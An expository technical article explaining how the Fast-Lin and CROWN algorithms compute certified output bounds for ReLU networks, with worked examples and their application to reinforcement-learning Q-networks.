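# The Fast-Lin and CROWN verification methods and their use beyond image classifiers, including in reinforcement learning

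## What neural network verification asks, and what a Q-network is

Fast-Lin and CROWN are algorithms from 2018 that compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on each output of a trained neural network when its input can be anything in a known set. The set might contain, for example, every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step per pixel. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin to certify image classifiers, which means proving that no small change to an image alters its label. CROWN generalises Fast-Lin. Researchers have since applied the same kind of calculation to other networks, including the Q-networks of reinforcement learning, which score the actions available to a robot or a game-playing program.

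Both algorithms are methods for neural network verification, the attempt to prove that a network's outputs have some property for every input in a set. Testing cannot do this, because even a narrow range of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs. CROWN still matters in the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that extends CROWN, won first place.

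### Networks and perturbation sets

A feed-forward ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. Between layers, every number passes through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For an input x and m layers:

z₁ = W₁x + b₁

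zₖ = Wₖ ReLU(zₖ₋₁) + bₖ for k = 2, …, m

f(x) = zₘ

In a classifier, f(x) gives one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single linear function, and its minimum and maximum over a simple set of inputs would be easy to write down. The difficulty comes from neurons whose input can be negative for some network inputs and positive for others.

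An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Researchers have found adversarial examples for image classification, object detection, speech recognition and malware detection. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) cites a demonstration in which one made an autonomous vehicle swerve into another lane.

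The perturbation set defines what "slightly" means. It is usually the set of all points within distance ε of some input x₀, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any single coordinate. With two inputs, the three sets are a diamond, a circle and a square, respectively. For images, an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, which the 2026 competition used for its vision-transformer benchmark, lets every colour value change by up to one brightness step at the same time. An ℓ1 limit of the same size allows only one such step in total across the whole picture.

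A single ε suits images because all pixels have the same scale. The inputs to a robot's network may include positions, angles and joint torques, which have different units and measurement errors, so Everett and colleagues give each coordinate its own limit. The square becomes a rectangle, and a coordinate the robot knows exactly gets a limit of zero.

### Attacks and certified radii

For any input that a network handles correctly, there is a smallest perturbation that changes the decision. Weng and colleagues call its size the minimum adversarial distortion, r₀. Computing r₀ is almost never feasible for a network of useful size, but attacks and certified radii give upper and lower bounds on it. An attack searches for an adversarial example, and if it finds one with a perturbation of size 0.2, then r₀ is at most 0.2. A certified radius is a lower bound, so a proof that no perturbation smaller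 than 0.05 changes the decision shows that r₀ is at least 0.05. A certified radius is more useful the closer it is to r₀, since even zero is always a valid one.

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, even if the attack was strong. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network on an image of a handwritten eight. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the network's gradient towards a mistake, for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. The network still classified the worst image the attack found within ε = 0.1 as an eight, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same limit that it classified as a two.

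To certify a decision at a fixed ε, one looks at margins. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, put the problem this way: for the correct class y and each rival class y′, find

minimum over x in the perturbation set of f(x)_y − f(x)_y′

If this minimum is above zero for every rival, the label cannot change. A guaranteed positive lower bound on each minimum is enough to prove this, so a verifier does not need the exact value. Repeating the test with ε chosen by bisection gives a certified radius.

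### Sound, complete, and "not certified"

A verifier is sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other in finite time for any network. These standard definitions appear in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). Fast-Lin and CROWN are sound but incomplete. Complete verification is slow because the exact problem is NP-complete. Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

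When an incomplete verifier returns "not certified", either the decision can change within the perturbation set or the bound was too loose to show that it cannot. The user cannot tell which from the output alone. In ordinary software verification, the second case is a false alarm. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) attributes false alarms to over-approximation, which adds behaviours that the program never shows, and one of these may break the rule being checked. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives an example in which a small network classifies inputs by the sign of its output. The network is robust, but a simple bounding method gives the output range [−1, 1] for each of three input ranges. Because that range includes both positive and negative values, the method cannot certify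 the network's decision.

So an input that a method fails to certify may still be robust, and the share of inputs it certifies is a lower limit on the share that are truly robust. Certifying a decision that can change is a far worse error, because people may rely on the certificate. The competition likewise penalizes wrong answers but not inconclusive ones. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

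Soundness is usually proved for arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. Urban and Miné note that complete methods are typically not sound for floating-point arithmetic, although some incomplete methods account for rounding. This small gap has caused problems in practice. Earlier rounds of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, with both answers in principle correct. In 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly. If the output missed its conditions by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the organisers no longer used the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

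### Interval bound propagation

The simplest sound method, and the one against which Fast-Lin and CROWN have to justify their extra cost, is interval bound propagation (IBP). It carries two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit. Gowal and colleagues write the step through a linear layer using the centre μ and the half-width r of each interval:

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the ends of this interval gives the ends of the interval after ReLU. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

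*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to do by hand, a toy network that steers an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output, the steering angle, is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the steering angle never exceeds 20.

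| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 1 | [4, 6] |
| y | 3 | 2 | [1, 5] |
| 2x + 3y | 19 | 8 | [11, 27] |
| x + y | 8 | 3 | [5, 11] |
| Output according to IBP | 11 | 11 | [0, 22] |
| True output, x + 2y | 11 | 5 | [6, 16] |

IBP cannot prove the property, even though it holds with a margin of four. An output of 22 would require the first neuron to output 27, which needs x = 6 and y = 5, and the second to output 5, which needs x = 4 and y = 1. No single input does both. IBP keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it loses the fact that both depend on the same x and y, and the subtraction combines incompatible worst cases. This is called the dependency problem. The ReLUs don't contribute to the error here, because both neurons stay positive over the whole input range. The network is therefore just the linear function x + 2y, yet IBP reports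 a range more than twice as wide as the true one.

One fix is to split the input range and bound each part. With y between 1 and 3 the output interval is [2, 16], and with y between 3 and 5 it is [6, 20]. Neither exceeds 20, so the property holds. Splitting always takes more runs, and the number of parts can grow quickly when there are many inputs. The other fix is to keep 2x + 3y and x + y as expressions, subtract one from the other, and substitute numbers only at the end, which gives [6, 16] directly. Wang and colleagues built both fixes into a verifier, ReluVal, and found that keeping expressions cut the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals.

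ReluVal keeps a linear expression for a neuron only when the sign of the neuron's input is certain. When the sign is uncertain, ReLU is not linear over the range of possible inputs, so ReluVal replaces the expression with numeric bounds. Fast-Lin and CROWN keep linear expressions past such neurons by bounding ReLU between two straight lines. This preserves much of the dependence on the input, but not all of it. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) still describes the dependency problem as a fundamental issue for both linear and interval bounds.

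The same problem arises when bounding the margin between two classes. Both class scores depend on the last hidden layer, and subtracting one score's interval from the other's ignores this, as in the steering example. Gowal and colleagues avoid the problem at the last layer by merging the subtraction into that layer's weights and bounding the difference directly.

### States, actions and Q-values

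In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts repeatedly and collects rewards. At each step it receives a state s, a list of numbers such as its own speed and the positions of nearby pedestrians, and takes an action a from a fixed set. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

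The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there with that action:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(t) | s(0) = s, a(0) = a ]

A Q-network is a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the Q-value of each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

A Q-network computes its outputs as a classifier does, with actions in place of classes, so any method that bounds a ReLU network's outputs applies unchanged to a ReLU Q-network. The bounds are on the network's Q-values, which Everett and colleagues explicitly describe as approximations. A guaranteed lower bound of 3 on an output means that the network's estimate cannot fall below 3 for any state in the perturbation set. If training left the network with a poor estimate of future reward, the actual reward could still be lower than 3.

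The perturbation set is also built around a different point. To certify a classifier, one usually starts from a clean image and asks what an adversary could turn it into. A deployed agent has only an observation of the state, which noise or an adversary may have shifted, so the set surrounds that observation and contains every state that could be the true one.

### What changes when the output is an action

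Everett and colleagues name three differences between certifying a classifier and certifying a network that makes decisions. The most immediate is that the agent has to act. A classifier's certificate leaves the label unchanged and reports whether it is sensitive to the possible perturbations, with "unsure" as a possible result. Someone can then set a doubtful image aside. A robot about to meet a pedestrian has to act immediately, since carrying on is also an action, and a warning that its preferred action is sensitive does not rank the alternatives. Everett and colleagues therefore replace the verification question with the problem of finding the action that is best in the worst case, given a limit on the perturbation. They call this robust decision-making. Their algorithm, CARRL, chooses an action by comparing guaranteed lower bounds on the Q-values.

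Loose bounds are therefore a more serious problem for an agent that compares them to choose an action than for a classifier, where they prevent a robust prediction from being certified. They can lead the agent to choose a worse action. Suppose the true worst-case values of two actions are 5 and 4, and their computed lower bounds are 2 and 3. Both bounds are valid, but the agent chooses the second action because its lower bound is higher, even though its true worst case is worse.

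Mistakes also differ in severity. Classification has a correct label, and the usual practice is to penalise all wrong labels equally. A decision problem may have no single correct action, and one poor choice may lose a second while another causes a collision. Q-values give a common scale for comparing such choices. The contrast is partly one of convention, since a designer can penalise some misclassifications more than others, but unlike Q-values, a classifier's scores do not themselves measure how bad each mistake would be.

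Finally, an agent's action affects what it observes next. A wrong label is penalized immediately but doesn't affect the next image, whereas a robot that takes a wrong turn ends up in a different place, with different observations and future rewards. Everett and colleagues rely on the Q-value to account for these later effects, and describe this as a first step towards bringing feedback into certification. The step is limited because their bound covers uncertainty only about the current observation. The expectation in the definition of Q is taken over the environment's own transitions, so it doesn't account for an adversary who also distorts the next observation.

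## How Fast-Lin and CROWN compute guaranteed output bounds

Certifying a classifier requires a guaranteed lower bound on a margin, and an agent such as CARRL requires guaranteed lower bounds on Q-values. Fast-Lin and CROWN compute both by building a linear function of the input that stays at or below the network's output everywhere in the perturbation set, then finding its minimum over that set with a one-line calculation. The maximum of another linear function, which stays at or above the output, gives the upper bound.

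Fast-Lin and CROWN can bound any weighted combination of the network's outputs, c·f(x), where c is a row vector of weights. If c has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, c·f(x) is a single output, such as one class score or one action's Q-value. If c has a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere, it is the difference between two outputs.

### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Suppose we already have lower and upper bounds, l and u, on each hidden neuron's pre-activation y, the number that enters its ReLU. These bounds divide the neurons into three kinds, shown in the table.

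| Neuron | Condition | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | l ≥ 0 | y | y |
| Always inactive | u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | a·y, with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | s·(y − l), with s = u/(u − l) |

Only unstable neurons introduce approximation error, because ReLU is exactly linear over the input range of an always-active or always-inactive neuron. For an unstable neuron, the upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards between these points, so it never rises above the line. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below ReLU. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75y + 0.75, with slope s = 0.75.

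The two methods differ only in a. Fast-Lin sets a equal to s, which makes the lines parallel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets a differ from s and picks it for each neuron using that neuron's l and u.

### Substituting backwards from the output

Each output is a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer, plus a bias. For example, an output might be 2·ReLU(y₁) − 3·ReLU(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ both range from −1 to 3. To bound it from below, the methods replace ReLU(y₁) with its lower line, a·y₁, because its weight is positive. They replace ReLU(y₂) with its upper line, 0.75y₂ + 0.75, because its weight is negative and a larger ReLU(y₂) makes the output smaller. The resulting lower bound is 2a·y₁ − 2.25y₂ − 2.25, which contains no ReLU from this layer.

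Now y₁ and y₂ are themselves weighted sums of the ReLUs one layer further back. Insert those sums, collect the coefficients, and replace the ReLUs with lines again. After the first hidden layer only the network's input x is left. This is backward substitution. In the notation of the layer equations given earlier, with m layers, the coefficients follow a short recursion:

Aₘ = c

Vₖ = Aₖ₊₁ Wₖ₊₁ and Aₖ = Vₖ Dₖ, for k = m−1, …, 1

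A₀ = A₁ W₁

Vₖ holds the coefficients of the ReLUs in layer k. Dₖ is a diagonal matrix with one entry per neuron, the slope of the line that replaces it. The entry is 1 for an always-active neuron and 0 for an always-inactive one. For an unstable neuron it is a if the neuron's coefficient in Vₖ is zero or positive, and s if the coefficient is negative. The outcome is

c·f(x) ≥ A₀x + d for every x in the perturbation set

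The constant d adds up the biases, each weighted by its layer's coefficients, and the intercepts of the upper lines:

d = Σₖ Aₖbₖ − Σ Aₖ,ᵢ lₖ,ᵢ

The first sum runs over all layers, and the second runs over the unstable neurons with a negative coefficient in Vₖ. In the small example, the entry of A for y₂ is −2.25 and l is −1, so the second sum contributes the −2.25 found above. Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound on c·f(x). In that case, s goes with positive coefficients and a with negative ones, and the second sum runs over the unstable neurons with positive coefficients.

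The sign of the accumulated coefficient in Vₖ determines which line is used, and this sign can differ from that of a single weight. For example, if a neuron has a negative weight into a second neuron, and that second neuron contributes negatively to the output, the first neuron pushes the output up.

In Fast-Lin, a and s are equal, so Dₖ does not depend on any signs. Each layer needs only one diagonal matrix for all outputs, and the upper and lower bounds share the same A₀ and differ only in d. Weng and colleagues describe this as the key to the method's speed. In CROWN, the entries of Dₖ can differ between outputs and between the lower and upper bounds, so the method needs two sets of coefficients.

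Backward substitution removes all of IBP's error on the steering network from the previous section. The network's output is the first hidden neuron minus the second, so V₁ = (1, −1). Both neurons are active over the whole input range, so A₁ is also (1, −1), and multiplying it by the first layer's weights gives A₀ = (2 − 1, 3 − 1) = (1, 2). The resulting bound, x + 2y, is exactly the function the network computes on that range.

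Unstable neurons bring back part of the dependency problem. The final bound assumes that every unstable neuron's output lies on its unfavourable line. A neuron's actual output is on the upper line only when its input is exactly l or u, and there may be no single input x that puts all the neurons on their unfavourable lines.

### From a linear function to a number

The last step is to find the minimum of A₀x + d over the perturbation set. When the set contains all points within ℓp distance ε of x₀, the answer has a closed form:

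minimum = −ε‖A₀‖_q + A₀x₀ + d, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

To see why, write x as x₀ + εv, where v has ℓp norm at most 1. Only the term εA₀v depends on v. The maximum of A₀v over such v is, by definition, the dual norm of A₀, which is its ℓq norm, ‖A₀‖_q. The set of such v is symmetric, so the minimum is −‖A₀‖_q. The upper bound adds ε‖A₀‖_q to the value of its own linear function at x₀.

For A₀ = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the three usual perturbation sets give:

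| Perturbation limit | q | ‖A₀‖_q | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (each input may change by 0.1) | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 (straight-line distance of 0.1) | 2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 (total change of 0.1) | ∞ | 4 | 0.4 |

An ℓ∞ limit lets an adversary change every input by the full amount at once, so every coefficient affects the bound. Under an ℓ1 limit, the adversary does best by putting the entire change into the input whose coefficient has the largest absolute value. If each input has its own limit, as in Everett and colleagues' work on robots, each coefficient's absolute value is multiplied by that input's limit.

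The calculation needs no optimisation software and also identifies the input that minimises the linear function. For an ℓ∞ limit, this input is the corner of the box where each coordinate moves in the direction opposite to the sign of its coefficient. That corner may not be an adversarial example, because the linear function may be well below the network's output there.

The closed form requires linear bounds. Zhang and colleagues also describe a variant of CROWN that bounds an activation function with a parabola on one side, which makes the last step a quadratic program. They allow curvature only in bounds where it keeps the program convex, and solve it by projected gradient descent. In networks with more than one hidden layer, this variant substitutes back only to an earlier hidden layer, rather than to the input, and uses that layer's numeric bounds as the constraints.

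### Pre-activation bounds, layer by layer

The procedure so far assumes that l and u are known. The same procedure computes them, starting at the first layer. No ReLU comes before that layer's pre-activations, so they are exactly linear in x, and the closed form gives their true minimum and maximum. For neuron i, these are the pre-activation at x₀ minus and plus ε times the ℓq norm of row i of W₁.

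These limits determine which first-layer neurons are unstable and where their bounding lines go. Fast-Lin and CROWN then treat the second layer's pre-activations as the outputs of a two-layer network and substitute backward from each one to the input, which gives l and u for the second layer. They compute the third layer's bounds from those of the first two, and so on up to the output.

Every hidden neuron therefore gets its own substitution all the way back to x, whereas IBP computes each layer's intervals from those of the previous layer. The extra computation is useful because l and u determine the size of the error at each unstable neuron. At y = 0, where its graph bends, ReLU is zero but the upper line has height −ul/(u − l). This height is 0.75 when l = −1 and u = 3, and 1.5 when the computed bounds are twice as wide, at −2 and 6. Wider bounds can also make a neuron count as unstable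 even though its sign is fixed.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a loose bound in an early layer makes the bounds in later layers even looser, which they expect to be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks. They also point out that the method loses tightness because it bases the lines for each neuron only on that neuron's own interval from l to u, ignoring the other neurons in its layer, even though backward substitution tracks how neurons vary together when it bounds later layers.

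### Why the bound is sound

Each replacement errs in the safe direction. Where a ReLU has a positive coefficient, the method substitutes a line that is never higher than the ReLU. Where the coefficient is negative, it substitutes a line that is never lower, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. So each round of substitution can only lower the expression or leave it unchanged, for every x in the perturbation set. If Lₖ(x) is the expression after the lines have replaced the ReLUs of layer k, then

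c·f(x) ≥ Lₘ₋₁(x) ≥ … ≥ L₁(x) = A₀x + d

The upper line bounds ReLU only between l and u, so the argument also depends on l and u being correct. They are exact in the first layer. If they are correct up to some layer, applying the chain of inequalities to the network cut off just after the next linear step shows that they are correct for the next layer too. By induction, they are correct in every layer.

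Zhang and colleagues prove this result for any pair of lines that enclose the activation function between l and u. Fast-Lin is the special case in which the network uses ReLU and the two lines have equal slopes. A poor choice of slope can loosen the bound, but the bound remains valid. The proof also covers tanh, sigmoid and any other activation function, given an upper and a lower line for it, which is how CROWN extends to networks that Fast-Lin cannot handle.

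### Bounding a difference of two outputs

Subtracting an upper bound on the rival class's score from a lower bound on the correct class's score gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but a loose one because, as in the steering example, the two bounds may belong to different inputs.

Suppose the linear bounds have coefficients (3, 1) for the correct class and (2, 1) for the rival, under an ℓ∞ limit of ε. Bounding the scores separately subtracts 4ε from the correct class's score and adds 3ε to the rival's, so the margin shrinks by 7ε. The difference of the two functions has coefficients (1, 0), and its minimum is ε below its value at x₀, because both scores rise and fall together with the inputs and most of that movement cancels.

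Weng and colleagues get this gain by replacing the last weight matrix with a single row, the correct class's weights minus the rival's, before running backward substitution, and CROWN does the same. This is equivalent to choosing c with a 1 for the correct class and a −1 for the rival. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last layer in the same way with IBP. In Fast-Lin, merging cannot loosen the bound. The coefficients for the difference between the two outputs are one output's coefficients minus the other's, so by the triangle inequality their norm is at most the sum of the two separate norms. The intercept terms obey a similar inequality.

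IBP combines the two rows of the last layer, then uses interval bounds for the last hidden layer. Fast-Lin and CROWN carry the combined row back to the input by backward substitution, so changes shared by the two outputs can cancel at more layers than with IBP. For a Q-network, c can likewise represent the difference between two actions' Q-values.

### Searching for the largest certified radius

The procedure tests one ε at a time, and a positive lower bound on the margin makes that ε a certified radius.

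The largest such ε can't be solved for directly, even though ε appears in the closed form as a simple factor, because the other terms also depend on it. A larger perturbation set widens l and u, which changes the slopes and can turn stable neurons into unstable ones, so A₀ and d change as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a binary search, as Fast-Lin does. For each ε it tries, the search computes all the bounds from the first layer up. If the margin's lower bound is positive, it tries a larger ε. Otherwise it tries a smaller one, and it continues until the range is narrow enough. Weng and colleagues allowed at most 15 iterations in their experiments, and 15 halvings shrink an interval by a factor of about 33,000.

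This search gives a radius for one rival class. Repeating it for every rival and taking the smallest radius rules out a change to any other label within that radius. The hidden-layer bounds at a given ε do not depend on the rival, so an implementation can reuse them across rivals.

The guarantee still holds if the search stops early. Each ε that passes the test is proved separately, so the largest one that has passed is a valid radius even if a longer search would have found a larger one. This is also true if the bound does not always fall as ε grows, which could happen in CROWN when a neuron's lower slope switches from one value to another. The search might then miss a larger radius, but the one it returns is still proved.

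### Running time

For a network with m layers of n neurons each, and n outputs, Zhang and colleagues give the running time of CROWN as O(m²n³). Most of this time is spent on the hidden layers. To bound the n neurons of layer k, CROWN carries n rows of coefficients back through k layers. Each step back multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations, so layer k takes about kn³ operations. Summing over all m layers gives the factor m². Doubling the depth therefore makes the calculation take about four times as long, and doubling the width about eight times.

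Running the network on one input takes about mn² operations. Computing the bounds at one ε therefore takes as much computation as running the network on a number of inputs proportional to mn, which is in the thousands for four layers of 1,000 neurons. IBP takes the equivalent of two runs. The binary search repeats the bound computation for each value of ε it tries. The last layer takes little computation when only one margin matters, because only one row is propagated backwards instead of n.

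Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which standard numerical libraries run efficiently and in parallel. Fast-Lin can also store the product of a layer's weights and slopes and reuse it for later layers, because its slopes do not depend on which output it is bounding. CROWN cannot do this wherever a neuron's two bounding lines have different slopes.

The cost is polynomial in the size of the network, whereas complete verifiers such as Reluplex can take exponential time.

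### Other routes to the same bounds

Several groups arrived at this calculation at about the same time from different starting points. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, began with a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Their program treats every neuron's value as a variable and replaces each unstable ReLU with the triangle bounded by the upper line, the line 0 and the line y. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains ReLU's graph between l and u. The minimum of this LP relaxation is a valid lower bound on the margin, but solving it for every image and every rival class takes too long.

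Wong and Kolter use duality to avoid solving this linear program. Every linear program that minimises has a dual that maximises, and any point that satisfies the dual's constraints, optimal or not, gives a lower bound on the original minimum. For a ReLU network, they show that the dual has the form of a network run backwards, much like backpropagation. Its only free variables are numbers α between 0 and 1, one for each unstable neuron. They fix each α at u/(u − l), which makes the backward pass linear.

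That value is Fast-Lin's slope s, so the two methods compute the layer-by-layer bounds in the same way. Weng and colleagues acknowledge the match and call it a coincidence of two different frameworks. They chose parallel lines because these are fast to compute, while Wong and Kolter justified their value by the geometry of the relaxation.

Salman and colleagues explain the match by identifying the dual variable α with the slope of the lower line, the a of the table above. Setting α to u/(u − l) gives Fast-Lin, and choosing it for each neuron by CROWN's rule gives CROWN. Both methods therefore compute a feasible point of the dual without searching for the best one, so solving the LP relaxation exactly, with the same l and u, always gives bounds at least as tight as either method's.

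Researchers in program analysis reached similar methods through abstract interpretation, which tracks a simplified description of all the values a program could produce. Salman and colleagues group Fast-Lin with DeepZ and Neurify, two verifiers from 2018, because all three bound an unstable ReLU between parallel lines. They group CROWN with DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019. Both allow the two lines to have different slopes, and choose the lower line's slope for each neuron to reduce the gap between that line and the ReLU. Both also handle other activation functions. When they use the same lines on the same ReLU network, backward substitution gives the same bounds, apart from rounding. DeepPoly also accounts for floating-point errors, which weaken many soundness claims.

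The Fast-Lin paper also introduces Fast-Lip, which bounds how quickly the margin can change near x₀ (its local Lipschitz constant) by finding the largest possible size of each component of the gradient. Dividing the margin at x₀ by this bound gives a certified radius, as long as the radius stays within the region where the bound is valid.

### Software

The recursion above is for a plain stack of layers. Many networks have branches, connections that skip layers, or operations such as the attention step in a transformer, and working out the bounds by hand for each design is slow and error-prone. Xu, Shi and Zhang (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, generalised CROWN and related algorithms to any computational graph, the network of elementary operations through which a program computes its result. Their open-source library, auto_LiRPA,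 derives the bounds automatically, much as deep-learning software derives gradients. (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, their name for this family of methods.)

Xu and colleagues used the library to train transformers and image architectures such as DenseNet and ResNeXt with guaranteed bounds. Earlier implementations did not support these architectures. The bounds are differentiable, so a training program can adjust the network's weights to tighten the bounds. The library can also handle perturbations to things other than the input, and in one demonstration it bounded the effect of changes to the network's weights.

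The main descendant for users who want a full verifier is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. It combines CROWN-type bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, and further splits any case whose bound is too loose to decide it.

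## How the two methods choose slopes, with a worked example

For an unstable ReLU, Fast-Lin and CROWN use the same upper line, u/(u − l)·(y − l). This is the best straight upper line, because any line at or above ReLU at both l and u is also at or above this one everywhere between them. The lower line, a·y, has no single best slope, because raising a lifts the line for positive y but lowers it for negative y. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) calls a line tightest if no other valid line is closer to the function across the whole interval. By that definition, every slope from 0 to 1 gives a tightest lower line, so each method needs a further rule to pick one.

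Fast-Lin sets a = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. CROWN sets

a = 1 if u ≥ |l|

a = 0 if u < |l|

Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because it minimises the area between the lower line and ReLU. The area consists of two triangles, one on each side of zero:

area = ½ [a·l² + (1 − a)·u²]

This is a linear function of a, so its minimum is at a = 0 or a = 1. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the area is 4.5 at a = 0, 1.5 at Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75, and 0.5 at a = 1. In general, Fast-Lin's slope leaves an area of u|l|/2, while CROWN's leaves half the square of the smaller of u and |l|. The two areas are equal when u = |l|, and CROWN's rule reduces the area by a larger fraction as the interval becomes more lopsided.

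Fast-Lin's rule is faster to compute. Because its upper and lower lines are parallel, the sign of a coefficient affects only the constants, so one backward pass gives both bounds on an output, whereas CROWN needs a pass for each. On two large image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

### A Q-network with one input and two actions

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what the slopes do to a bound. Its input is a single number, the state s. (In this example s always means the state, not the slope of the upper line.) The network computes

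h₁ = ReLU(s + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(s − 1)

Q₁ = h₁ + h₂

Q₂ = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

Suppose the agent observes s = 0 with an error of up to 2, so the true state is between −2 and 2. For s below −1, both neurons output zero, so Q₁ = 0 and Q₂ = −0.5. Between −1 and 1, only h₁ is active and both Q-values rise with s. Above 1, Q₁ = 2s and Q₂ stays at 1.5. The true minima are therefore 0 for Q₁ and −0.5 for Q₂.

Both neurons are unstable, with intervals that are lopsided in opposite directions:

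| Neuron | Input y | l | u | Upper line | Fast-Lin's lower line | CROWN's lower line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | s + 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.75y + 0.75 | 0.75y | y |
| h₂ | s − 1 | −3 | 1 | 0.25y + 0.75 | 0.25y | 0 |

In Q₁ both neurons have positive weights, so a lower bound on Q₁ uses both lower lines:

Fast-Lin: 0.75(s + 1) + 0.25(s − 1) = s + 0.5

CROWN: (s + 1) + 0 = s + 1

Each of these functions is smallest at s = −2, where Fast-Lin gives −1.5 and CROWN gives −1.

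In Q₂ the weight on h₂ is negative, so a lower bound needs the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂:

Fast-Lin: 0.75(s + 1) − [0.25(s − 1) + 0.75] − 0.5 = 0.5s − 0.25

CROWN: (s + 1) − [0.25(s − 1) + 0.75] − 0.5 = 0.75s

The minima are again at s = −2 and equal −1.25 for Fast-Lin and −1.5 for CROWN. IBP uses only the ranges of the two neurons, 0 to 3 for h₁ and 0 to 1 for h₂. It gives 0 for Q₁ and 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 for Q₂.

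| Lower bound on | True minimum | IBP | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Q₂ | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.25 | −1.5 |

CROWN is tighter than Fast-Lin on Q₁ and looser on Q₂, so neither method is always tighter, even on outputs of the same network. The order of the two actions also changes, because Fast-Lin's bound is higher for action 2 and CROWN's is higher for action 1.

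### Why the smaller area can give the looser bound

At s = −2, the inputs to the two neurons are −1 and −3, so both ReLUs output zero. Each input is at its lower limit l, where the upper line is exact, so all of the error comes from the lower lines. Their values are −a₁ and −3a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the lower slopes for h₁ and h₂.

| Error at s = −2 | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Lower line for h₁ | 0.75 | 1 |
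| Lower line for h₂ | 0.75 | 0 |

CROWN's lower line for h₁ gives a bound 0.25 looser than Fast-Lin's, and its lower line for h₂ gives one 0.75 tighter. The bound on Q₁ uses both lines, so it improves by 0.5. The bound on Q₂ uses only the line for h₁, so it gets looser.

The area rule averages the line's error over the whole interval from l to u, but the final bound depends on the line's height at the single input that minimises the final linear function. For h₁, the line with slope 1 is exact on the three quarters of the interval where y is positive. It is furthest from ReLU at y = −1, which is where the minimum occurs in this example. CROWN chooses its slopes before computing which end of the interval gives the minimum.

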